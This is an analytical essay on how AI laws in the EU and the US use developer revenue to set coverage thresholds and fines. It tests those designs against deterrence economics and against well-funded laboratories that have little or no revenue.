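# Revenue-based penalties and the sources of frontier AI risk

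## How AI laws use a developer's revenue

Several laws and bills on artificial intelligence use a developer's revenue, the money it takes in before costs, to decide which companies must follow a rule, how large a fine can be, or both. European law calls annual revenue "turnover". Revenue is a reasonable guide to size for most kinds of business, but less so for frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If a fine is 3% of annual sales, a laboratory that has raised €3 billion from investors, spent much of it on training, and sold nothing would owe nothing. A competitor with an equally capable model and €10 billion in annual sales could owe €300 million for the same breach.

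No major AI law now in force produces quite that result. The EU AI Act sets fines as a percentage of revenue, but it also specifies a fixed sum that can apply instead. Most American AI laws don't use percentages. How close a law comes to that result depends on how it uses revenue.

### Three jobs for one number

A law can use a developer's revenue to decide whether a rule covers the developer (a coverage threshold) or to calculate a fine (the penalty base). It can also use revenue as a proxy for ability to pay, on the assumption that a company with large sales has the money to pay a fine.

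A law can use revenue for any one of these purposes without the others. A statute that exempts every developer below $500 million in revenue and fines the rest a flat $1 million uses revenue only to determine coverage. A statute that reaches every developer and caps the fine at 3% of turnover uses it only to set the maximum penalty. The use of revenue to gauge ability to pay is harder to assess, partly because drafters tend to assume the link without writing it into the text, and partly because revenue leaves out costs. A developer with €2 billion in sales and €3 billion in expenses loses €1 billion a year, yet a 3% fine could still reach €60 million. A laboratory with no sales but large cash reserves could easily pay that sum, yet would owe nothing if the fine were purely a percentage of revenue.

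AI laws also use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. American laws usually set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Compute is a measure of the model and revenue is a measure of the company, so one can be high while the other is low. This is clearest for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or modify it. Releasing such a model may bring in no money, but the developer is still subject to *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, which sets the fines for general-purpose models, because the Act counts a company as a provider whether or not it charges for its model. A percentage fine is then based on what the company earns from its other business, which is a lot for a large technology group and may be very little for a non-profit laboratory.

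Most fines in AI law are act-based sanctions, which a developer owes for breaking a rule, whether or not harm follows. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider that ignores a request for a document, supplies misleading information, or refuses access to a model that officials want to evaluate. A harm-based sanction is a penalty or damages that a developer owes only once harm has occurred. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, leans toward this type. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

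Act-based fines are meant to get a report written, an audit commissioned or an inspector let in before anything goes wrong, not to match the damage at stake. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, defines a "catastrophic" risk as one of more than $1 billion in property damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a single incident. Its ordinary fine is at most $1 million per violation per day, a thousandth of that damage figure. Whether revenue is a good base for such a fine is a separate question from whether a developer could pay for a disaster, and a rule that does well on one may do badly on the other.

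### The rules as they stand

The European Commission has had the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The EU AI Office, which acts for the Commission, has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those fail.

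In the United States, the binding law is state law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three statutes enacted so far: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's came first, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the inspiration for the other two. The same report lists which companies the policy should cover among the design choices California faces as it implements SB 53, so even in California the set of companies covered may change.

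Congress has passed no comparable law. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not formally attached to the revised bill. By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted it among three serious proposals for frontier AI, alongside the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a federal law like these would probably leave the state tests in place.

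The comparison includes a proposed framework that Anthropic (2026), itself a frontier developer, published in June, because it uses revenue both to determine which companies governments should regulate and to set penalties. The FRONTIER figures in the table come from the July text.

| Rule | Who falls under it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (in force) | Any provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market; no revenue test | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
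| California, SB 53 (enacted) | Frontier developer: more than 10²⁶ operations. Large: also more than $500 million in annual gross revenue | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (enacted) | Large developers, on the same $500 million line | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (bill) | Frontier developer: more than 10²⁶ operations. Large: also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for failures of registration |
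| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 (proposal) | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Scales with global annual revenue; no percentage given |

Illinois's measure defines a large frontier developer in much the same way as California's and New York's. In June, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared all three with an earlier federal draft, which set the threshold at $500 million in revenue, and found their definitions largely in line with the draft's.

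### The European fine below €500 million

People often shorten Article 101 to "3% of turnover". For many of the firms it covers, that is wrong. The maximum is the higher of two amounts, so for a provider with worldwide turnover T it is

maximum fine = max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal when T is €500 million. Above that, the maximum fine rises with turnover, to €150 million at €5 billion and €300 million at €10 billion. Below it, the maximum stays at €15 million, which is 30% of annual turnover for a provider with a turnover of €50 million and three times annual turnover for one with €5 million. For the laboratory that has raised €3 billion and sold nothing, €15 million is 0.5% of the money raised.

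The fixed sum corrects the worst defect of a percentage, which is that it falls to zero when a firm has no sales. But a €15 million fine could put a start-up with a dozen staff out of business and would barely affect a well-funded laboratory, and Article 101 relies on the Commission's discretion to distinguish between them. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement along with proportionality, and must take account of the provider's commitments, including those in codes of practice. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These provisions can lower the fine for a firm that could not bear it, but they do not allow the Commission to fine a firm with no sales more than €15 million, even if the firm has a great deal of cash.

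Article 99, the AI Act's general article on penalties, caps fines for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, at the lower of a percentage of revenue and a fixed amount, instead of the higher. Article 101 has no such concession, so a small provider of a general-purpose model can still be fined up to €15 million.

This looks like an oversight, or at least seems harsh on start-ups. Extending the concession would cut the maximum fine for a provider with €2 million in turnover from €15 million to €60,000. But it would also bring back the problem at the start of this section, because a provider with no turnover would face a maximum fine of zero. The EU's general definition of a small or medium-sized company requires fewer than 250 staff and *either* a low turnover *or* a small balance sheet, so a laboratory with a hundred researchers, no sales and billions in the bank could plausibly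 qualify. A concession that tested assets as well as turnover would avoid this.

Article 101 bases the cap on turnover from the preceding financial year, so the cap can be low for a frontier developer whose revenue has only recently grown. If a provider's sales rise from €1 billion one year to €10 billion the next, a fine imposed late in the second year would be capped at €30 million, about 0.3% of its annual sales by then. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house may therefore never come within Article 101, however fines are calculated.

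### What the American tests ask for

California's SB 53 has two tiers. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer and must also publish and follow a safety framework. The statute's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as a laboratory with no sales and no high-revenue affiliates, therefore has duties under the statute but cannot be fined under it for neglecting them.

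The first federal draft kept this design. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The July FRONTIER Act instead required both gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, measured over the preceding 36 months and counting affiliates. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over those three years would meet the July definition but not the June one.

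Under the July text, a developer's duties depend on its tier. Every frontier developer must provide a transparency report when it deploys a model, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit, register with the Commerce Department and provide regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. A very large developer must also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess its risk management at least every six months.

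Anthropic's test has similar ingredients and a different connective. Above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American figure, a developer is covered if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI *or* spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The effect of that one word shows up with two invented companies, both of which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations:

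- Company A spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and sells nothing. It is not a large developer in California. Nor is it one under the July FRONTIER text, since it fails the revenue half of the test. Anthropic's framework covers it, through spending.
- Company B has $600 million a year in AI sales and spends $200 million a year on AI development. California counts it as large. The FRONTIER text does not, because $600 million over 36 months is short of $1 billion. Anthropic's framework covers it, through revenue.

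Both companies escape the heavier duties if a developer must meet both conditions, but both are covered if meeting either one is enough. A legislator may reasonably prefer the narrower test, because audits and frameworks require money and staff time, which are a burden for a company with no income. But the revenue threshold in the FRONTIER test is oddly low for that purpose, at about $17 million a year alongside spending of more than $300 million a year. A company that spends that much and earns less than $17 million from sales has probably chosen not to sell, or is very new. The revenue condition therefore seems to do little except exempt well-funded laboratories that have no product, which are the developers one would least expect to struggle with the cost of an audit.

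Definitions of revenue also differ. California and the FRONTIER text count gross revenue from any source, including affiliates' revenue, so a small AI laboratory inside a large retail or advertising group passes the revenue test because of the group's other business. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. It would cover a diversified group with little AI revenue only if the group met the spending test, as most groups that train frontier models presumably would.

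The laws also measure revenue at different times. Suppose a laboratory starts selling in January and takes in $2 billion by the summer. California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the laboratory becomes a large developer only in the following January. The FRONTIER text measures revenue over a rolling window on the first day of each month. The laboratory would enter the large class within weeks of passing $50 million and would then, once the Act had been in effect for a year, have 90 days to publish its framework. Monthly measurement is the better design for a company whose revenue can go from nothing to billions in a few quarters.

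Lawmakers will have to change the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The bill lets the official in charge raise them, and requires the official to consider doing so at least every two years, but gives no power to lower them. Yet it also requires the official to set them where they capture the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If training becomes cheaper, such developers could spend less, earn less and use less compute than the current thresholds require. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year.

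### Fixed fines and what they amount to

Many American fines are fixed sums, and revenue mainly decides which developers are covered. Once a developer is covered, its size no longer affects the maximum fine. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just crossed $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. New York's $3 million maximum for a repeated violation is 0.6% and 0.03% for the same two companies. Fines for several violations would add up, but 300 separate violations in California would be needed to reach what Article 101 allows for a single infringement by a company with the equivalent of $10 billion in turnover.

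Daily fines narrow the gap considerably. The FRONTIER Act treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million. The total passes 3% of revenue after 30 days for a company with $1 billion in revenue, and after 300 days for one with $10 billion. Daily fines therefore matter most for long refusals, such as refusing to publish a framework or to let an auditor see records. They have much less effect on short breaches. An incident report that arrives ten days late exposes a developer to at most $10 million, regardless of the developer's size.

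A fixed fine has an advantage over a percentage of revenue because it doesn't shrink when a developer has low sales. In the FRONTIER text, the maximum fine of $1 million for breaking the transparency and reporting rules applies to any frontier developer, large or not, so Company A above would face the same maximum as a rival with $10 billion in sales. However, Company A has fewer duties, so there are fewer violations it could be fined for.

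The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. It applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a developer at that threshold, a year of fines is about 1% of average annual spending on AI. A company that doesn't want to disclose its owners, as registration requires, might pay the fine instead, although the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction.

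California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied its largest fines to the cost of training rather than revenue. The FRONTIER Act takes another approach for emergency orders, which carry their own daily fines.

Anthropic's framework is the American proposal closest to the European approach. Its civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and scale with global annual revenue. The framework also uses spending to decide which developers it covers, so that it includes those that have not yet earned much, such as Company A. If penalties scaled with revenue alone, Company A would pay nothing for ignoring its obligations. The framework sets neither a percentage nor a minimum. A fixed minimum like Europe's €15 million would partly fix this problem, as would scaling penalties with spending for developers covered because of their spending.

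## The case for fines that scale with revenue

Supporters of revenue-based fines argue first that a fixed fine weighs less on a large firm than on a small one. A fine of €1 million is about an hour's sales for a company that takes in €10 billion a year, and half a year's sales for one that takes in €2 million. A fine of 3% of annual revenue costs each company about eleven days of sales.

The European Commission has used both lump-sum and revenue-based fines in competition cases. Its 1998 guidelines started from a lump sum that depended on the gravity of the offence, and added 10% for each year the offence lasted. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Guidelines for Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*, a law firm's note on the later reform, reports constant criticism that the lump sums were disproportionate and discriminated against smaller companies. The European Commission's *Fines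 for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) explains that the guidelines also produced fines that were too low for large companies, especially those in long cartels covering a large volume of products, and for repeat offenders. In 2006 the Commission switched to a percentage of sales. Frontier AI has far fewer firms, but they also range from start-ups to some of the largest companies in the world, so a lump sum would probably draw both complaints again.

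### Revenue as a sign of use and means

Some writers also favour using revenue to decide which companies a rule covers. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that lawmakers who want to spare start-ups should exempt companies with low revenue. Both work at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so stands to gain from the exemption. They point out that a small team can raise a lot of money and spend much of it on training, so a threshold based on cost or compute puts it in the same class as a much larger company. Revenue comes later, once customers are paying for a product, and by then the company can afford a legal team, outside counsel and accountants to help with audits. They also think the law should regulate how people use AI, not how developers build it, and they favour revenue partly because it reflects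 use.

In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a later conversation between the two, Appenzeller describes start-ups of perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. Writing an impact report would be a major task for them. But he also mentions a company with a staff in the tens that reached an annual sales rate of $500 million after about 15 months of selling. California's law would put a company with that much revenue in the same class as Google.

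This objection to California's threshold is weaker than it looks. The company could hire ten lawyers and compliance staff at $300,000 each for 0.6% of its revenue. Finding and managing them would take time, but the company would struggle to pay them only if its other costs consumed nearly all its revenue. That can happen. As Appenzeller and Perault acknowledge, training is so expensive that even substantial revenue may be a misleading measure of what a company can spend on compliance.

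They are less persuasive on where to set the threshold. They reasonably reject a Colorado proposal's $5 million as too low, and suggest considering much higher figures, such as the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal. That would exempt a specialist laboratory with $60 billion in annual sales, even though a company that size is not a start-up. A legislator can accept their reasons for using revenue and still choose a much lower threshold. Perault also agrees with critics who ask why lawmakers should exempt small companies from bad rules instead of writing good ones. The two would prefer rules on harmful uses that apply to companies of every size, so a revenue threshold is their second choice.

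Their argument is about coverage, and a law could adopt it while fining every covered company the same amount. Anthropic goes further and proposes penalties that scale with revenue when a developer fails to conduct required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pairs those penalties with a government power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Anthropic has interests on both sides of this question, because it would be subject to the fines itself, but the same percentage would cost more for a competitor inside a larger technology group.

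Revenue is also a practical basis for fines because companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes, and auditors check it. A regulator can therefore start from a figure the company has already signed. Disputes are more likely when a law uses only part of a company's revenue. In 2011 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal substantially cut the fines on members of a construction recruitment cartel because the competition authority had used the wrong measure of affected sales. A similar dispute could arise over what counts as AI revenue in Anthropic's coverage test, such as how much of the subscription price to count when a company sells office software with a model built in. A penalty based on total global revenue avoids that question.

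### Harm divided by the chance of being caught

None of this determines how large a fine should be. The standard economic answer goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) formalized the problem. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) sets out the result and its later development.

Suppose an act causes harm h, and the authorities catch and fine the offender with probability p. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will commit the act if its gain is greater than the expected fine, p × F. The expected fine equals the harm when

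F = h/p.

If the harm is €10 million and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be €40 million. The expected fine is then €10 million, which deters a firm that would gain €6 million but not one that would gain €12 million. In the basic theory, the second firm should go ahead because its gain exceeds the harm. Some economists refuse to count an offender's gain as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell note that leaving it out would call for stronger deterrence, and possibly for deterring the act completely.

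They also show that a government can get the same deterrence more cheaply by raising the fine and spending less on detection, up to the limit of what the offender can pay. And if a rule punishes a firm only for falling below a standard, a fine higher than the formula requires does not discourage useful activity, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing. Regulators can therefore risk setting the fine too high, provided that they rarely punish compliant firms by mistake and that the standard is clear enough to follow. Most duties in frontier AI law, such as publishing a safety framework, have this form.

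The formula contains no revenue. Revenue enters if harm grows with sales. Let S be the sales that the offence affects, and suppose that the harm is a constant fraction k of them, so that h = kS. The right fine is then

F = (k/p) × S,

which is a percentage of affected sales. If the harm is 5% of affected sales and the chance of being caught is one half, the right fine is 10% of those sales. The same percentage suits every firm as long as k and p are the same for all of them. If large firms are easier to catch, perhaps because more people watch them, their percentage should be lower. And if an offence also does some harm a that has nothing to do with sales, the right fine becomes a/p + (k/p) × S, a fixed sum plus a percentage. The EU AI Act uses the same two ingredients, although it takes the larger of them instead of adding them together.

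Some harms from AI increase roughly with sales. A paid chatbot that gives bad medical advice or leaks personal data will probably hurt more people if it has more subscribers. The link is much weaker for the catastrophic risks that frontier laws mainly address, since criminals who steal a model can do the same damage with it however many customers it had.

### Cartels, and the laws that borrowed from them

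Revenue-based fines suit cartels best. Companies that agree to fix prices harm their customers by overcharging them, and the total overcharge grows with the cartel's sales. The European Commission cites an OECD study of selected cartels in which the median price increase was 15 to 20%.

To calculate a fine, the Commission starts with the company's annual sales of the product concerned, usually in the last full year of the infringement. It takes up to 30% of those sales, usually 15 to 20% for cartels, and multiplies the result by the number of years the company took part. It then adds a one-time "entry fee" of 15 to 25% of a year's sales, so that even a short cartel is costly, and adjusts the total for aggravating and mitigating circumstances. The fine may not exceed 10% of the company's overall annual turnover, which can include the turnover of its parent group, but reductions for cooperation,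 settlement or inability to pay can still lower it. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes the same basic method and limit.

For example, a company might sell €100 million of a product each year and belong to a five-year cartel that raises the price by 15%. Its customers would overpay by about €13 million a year, or €65 million in total. Before adjustments, the Commission's method would give a fine of €90 million to €125 million. That is at least h/p, as Becker's rule requires, if the chance of being caught is at least 72% at the low end of the range, or 52% at the high end. If the Commission catches a smaller share of cartels, the fine is too small, even without counting the harm to customers who stopped buying.

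Suppose the company sells nothing else. Its total turnover is €100 million, so the 10% limit cuts the fine to €10 million, less than a sixth of the harm. If the same company belonged to a group with €2 billion in turnover, the limit would be €200 million and the full fine would stand. The procedure uses affected sales to estimate the harm and total turnover only to limit the fine, so the limit can reduce the fine below the estimated harm.

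The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), borrowed the turnover-based limit but not the practice of starting from affected sales, which would often be hard to identify after a leak of personal data. For the more serious infringements, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For others it is €10 million or 2%. Within these limits, authorities weigh factors such as the gravity and duration of the infringement and the number of people affected. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models follow this pattern, with a limit of 3%. Becker's rule therefore supports the European AI fine only indirectly, because the percentage allows a fine that reflects the harm but officials have to work out the harm themselves.

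### What revenue-based fines distort

Economists have criticised basing fines on revenue, even for cartels. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) identifies three distortions, two of which matter for AI.

The least important drawback of revenue-based fines is their effect on prices. A cartel that expects to lose a share of its revenue to a fine, but still has to pay all its production costs, does better to sell less at a higher price. A fine that fails to stop the cartel can therefore increase the overcharge. In one simulation, production costs 30 per unit, the authorities succeed 40% of the time, and the fine is 30% of revenue. If the authorities act only after the cartel has run its full course, the price is about 67, compared with 65 under an ordinary monopoly, and consumers' benefit from the product is about 11% lower.

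Skipping a safety test is different from setting an illegal price, and the percentages for AI developers are much smaller. With a 3% fine and a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine is 0.9% of revenue, which would raise the price in the same model from 65 to about 65.1.

The distortion from total turnover is more serious. Bageri and colleagues object that a diversified firm can face a larger fine than a specialist for the same offence. Suppose two AI developers have equally capable models and €5 billion each in AI sales, but one is independent and the other belongs to a group with €300 billion in turnover. At 3%, the maximum fine is €150 million for the first and €9 billion for the second. If the same breach causes the same harm, Becker's formula does not justify the difference. However, if the law ignored group revenue, a large company could put its AI work in a subsidiary with few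 sales and face a much lower maximum. That risk justifies considering the group's resources, but it does not show that a sixty-fold difference in turnover means a sixty-fold difference in harm.

The third distortion comes from profit margins. Two firms with the same revenue can have very different profits, so a fine set at the same percentage of revenue can take a different share of each firm's profit. Bageri and colleagues compared companies that the Commission had convicted of taking part in cartels. Revenue was 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass and 117.4 times profit at Panasonic. They conclude that fines for the same illegal profit could differ by a factor of more than 20. They also point out that fines are larger relative to profit in industries with high research costs, and frontier AI largely fits that description. A €300 million fine would take 60% of annual profit from a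 developer with €10 billion in revenue and €500 million in profit, but 7.5% from a competitor with the same revenue and €4 billion in profit.

Bageri and colleagues would rather base cartel fines on the profits from the cartel, which economists can now estimate with reasonable precision. Nobody has comparable methods for estimating the harm when a developer fails to test a model or report an incident, so a rough measure like revenue is easier to justify in those cases. Their proposal is still useful because it shifts attention from the offender's size to what it gained from the offence.

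### A fine only has to beat the saving

The best defence of revenue-based fines makes use of that shift. It gives up the idea that a fine should match the damage from an AI catastrophe and considers only what a fine needs to do for duties to test, publish and report. A developer that ignores one of these duties gains the money and time it would have spent on complying. Polinsky and Shavell allow for this kind of gain in their model, with the example of a firm that saves money by not installing pollution controls. Call the saving c, and let q be the chance that the authorities detect the breach and impose the fine. Complying is then the cheaper choice if

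qF > c.

A legislator setting the fine needs to know only what compliance costs and how often regulators catch a breach, not whether a disaster would cost €1 billion or €1 trillion. If the duties are well chosen, complying with them reduces the risk of disaster.

If q is 0.3, the European fixed sum of €15 million gives an expected fine of €4.5 million, which deters only breaches that save less than that. Most published estimates of compliance costs are well below €4.5 million. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate by Koh and colleagues that complying with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some types of AI system. A €15 million fine would deter a breach that saved €400,000 even if the chance of detection were 3%.

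Estimates of reporting costs in the US are of a similar order. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* examines a federal proposal, made under President Biden, for quarterly reports on advanced models and computing clusters. The government expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At about $100 an hour, a rate California has used for lawyers' time, that is roughly $33,000 per company. Three trade associations said the estimate of hours was much too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company estimated the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500. This is a guess by someone with no obvious expertise in frontier models, but even the higher figure is less than a fifth of €4.5 million.

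California's fixed fine does worse on the same test. With q at 0.3, a maximum of $1 million per violation gives an expected fine of $300,000, below even the lower of those two figures. The daily fines in the federal FRONTIER Act would exceed the higher figure on the third day of a continuing breach. Overlapping laws make each of these conditions easier to meet, because a developer that has already written a safety framework for one government saves almost nothing by refusing to publish it for another. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer written before California passed its law, argues that a company already complying with similar rules in other states would have little extra to do.

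The chance of detection varies at least as much as the cost. Anyone can see that a developer has not published a required document, so q is close to 1 and the European fixed sum would deter breaches that save up to nearly €15 million. A developer that runs a weak version of a dangerous-capability test and reports a reassuring result is much harder to catch. If q is 0.05, the same fine deters only breaches that save up to €750,000. The Commission has had the power to fine model providers for only a few months, so there is little experience to use in estimating q for either kind of breach.

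Better audits would raise q. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors check more claims directly, aiming to rule out deception as well as error. But those audits are slower and more expensive, so they raise c along with q. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) list the costs of an outside review: the reviewers' fees, staff interviews, lawyers' time and the attention of senior managers. Some of these costs do not shrink with the scope of the review, so they weigh more heavily on a small company.

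A fine set purely as a percentage of turnover can fail to deter smaller developers when compliance costs the same for everyone. Suppose that compliance costs every developer €800,000 a year. With a 3% fine and q at 0.3, the expected fine is 0.9% of turnover, which exceeds €800,000 only if turnover is above about €89 million. Below that, a developer would save money by ignoring the rule, so costs of this kind call for a fixed minimum fine.

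Delay, by contrast, costs a developer more when it has more to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a launch date. A developer that tests properly may find a problem and have to postpone a release. Suppose a developer has €10 billion in turnover, a new model would add 20% to its sales, and half of the extra sales would be profit. Each week of delay then costs it about €19 million. An expected fine of €4.5 million would deter it from skipping a test that takes a day or so, but not one that takes a week. The 3% maximum is €300 million, which makes the expected fine €90 million, more than a four-week delay would cost.

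The same calculation works for a developer ten times as large, because the cost of delay and the fine both grow tenfold, whereas a fixed fine would stay the same. The European rule provides something close to a high minimum fine for the costs that every developer shares, plus a percentage of revenue for the costs that grow with sales. The condition qF > c justifies this design better than Becker's formula does.

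This defence depends on officials being willing to impose fines near the maximum. If the Commission typically fined a third of the maximum, the expected fine in the last example would be €30 million, and the developer would gain by skipping any test that took more than about a week and a half. The calculation also assumes that a developer's reasons to hurry are reflected in its sales. A laboratory with nothing to sell may be in just as much of a hurry to raise its next round of funding or to reach a capability before its rivals, and a fine based on revenue does nothing to offset that pressure.

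## Developers with large risk and little revenue

Several laboratories now have billions of dollars and plan to train models as capable as any in the world, but have almost no sales. Other developers have large sales but no profit, keep their strongest models in-house, or give their models away. Revenue is a poor guide to risk in all these cases, but for different reasons, some of which weaken a revenue-based fine much more than others.

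### Laboratories that sell almost nothing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the purest example. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence without selling other products along the way. In July 2026, when Dina (2026) reported on its latest investor in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its investment and access to its newest chips would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold, which SSI expects to do within a year.

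Published figures for SSI's funding conflict. Nvidia did not disclose what it paid, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, adds that to earlier rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion for a total of about $8 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites PitchBook data showing more than $7 billion. FutureSearch also found a web page that lists SSI's revenue as $1.2 million, apparently without any basis. A regulator who wanted to base a fine on money raised would have to demand the company's accounts.

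A fine of 3% of SSI's revenue would be nothing. The EU AI Act's fixed sum of €15 million (roughly $17 million) is about 0.2% of $8 billion, and it can apply only once SSI puts a model on the European market. If SSI has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it could face the FRONTIER bill's daily fines but not California's.

SSI could plausibly pass that compute threshold. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts that it will have about 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, with a wide range of 0.06 to 1.09. If SSI filled 0.29 gigawatts with H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, it would have about 200,000 of them, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each in training, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Newer chips would be faster. This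 capacity wouldn't in itself make SSI dangerous, and hardly anyone outside the company knows what its models can do, but a law that uses compute to identify serious developers would include it.

Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing a product (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). It now earns money from Tinker, a tool for customising models. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* cites a September report that put its annual sales rate above $100 million. The company has also agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, which Nvidia aims to start installing in early 2027. FutureSearch puts the cost of that capacity at roughly $50 billion, or about 500 years of sales at the September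 rate.

The third example is Reflection AI, which publishes open-weight models and was founded in 2024 by two former DeepMind researchers. Since July 2026 it has owed SpaceXAI $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, for computing power. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes the contract as running through 2029, but either company can now end it on 90 days' notice, so Reflection's firm commitment at any time is nearer $450 million. FutureSearch expects Reflection's annual sales rate to reach only $60 million by the end of 2027, with a range of $5 million to $380 million.

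| Laboratory | Money raised | Annual sales | Main model released | 3% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | None | None | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | More than $2 billion | Rate above $100 million, September 2026 | Inkling, July 2026 | About $3 million |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | Rate of $60 million forecast for end of 2027 | Beam 1.0, October 2026 | $1.8 million |

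Reflection would pay $1.8 million for about nine hours of computing under its SpaceXAI contract. It would also be slow to enter the large class under the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Its spending on computing alone would exceed the Act's $1 billion spending threshold after seven months, but on FutureSearch's central forecast it would probably not meet the revenue condition, more than $50 million over three years, until 2028. Until then it would not be subject to the annual audit. Thinking Machines would meet the revenue condition much sooner.

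More laboratories are starting out the same way. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver, has raised $1.1 billion, and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs has raised about $1 billion. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean recently raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company with 43 staff, according to a Financial Times report that AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* summarises.

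For companies like these, the reward for moving fast is a higher valuation. Investors valued Reflection at about $545 million in March 2025, $8 billion that October and $25 billion in March 2026, all before it released its flagship model. If skipping a month of tests let such a laboratory show its results sooner and added 1% to a $25 billion valuation, its owners would gain $250 million, none of which would appear in its turnover. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine under the European fixed sum would be €4.5 million.

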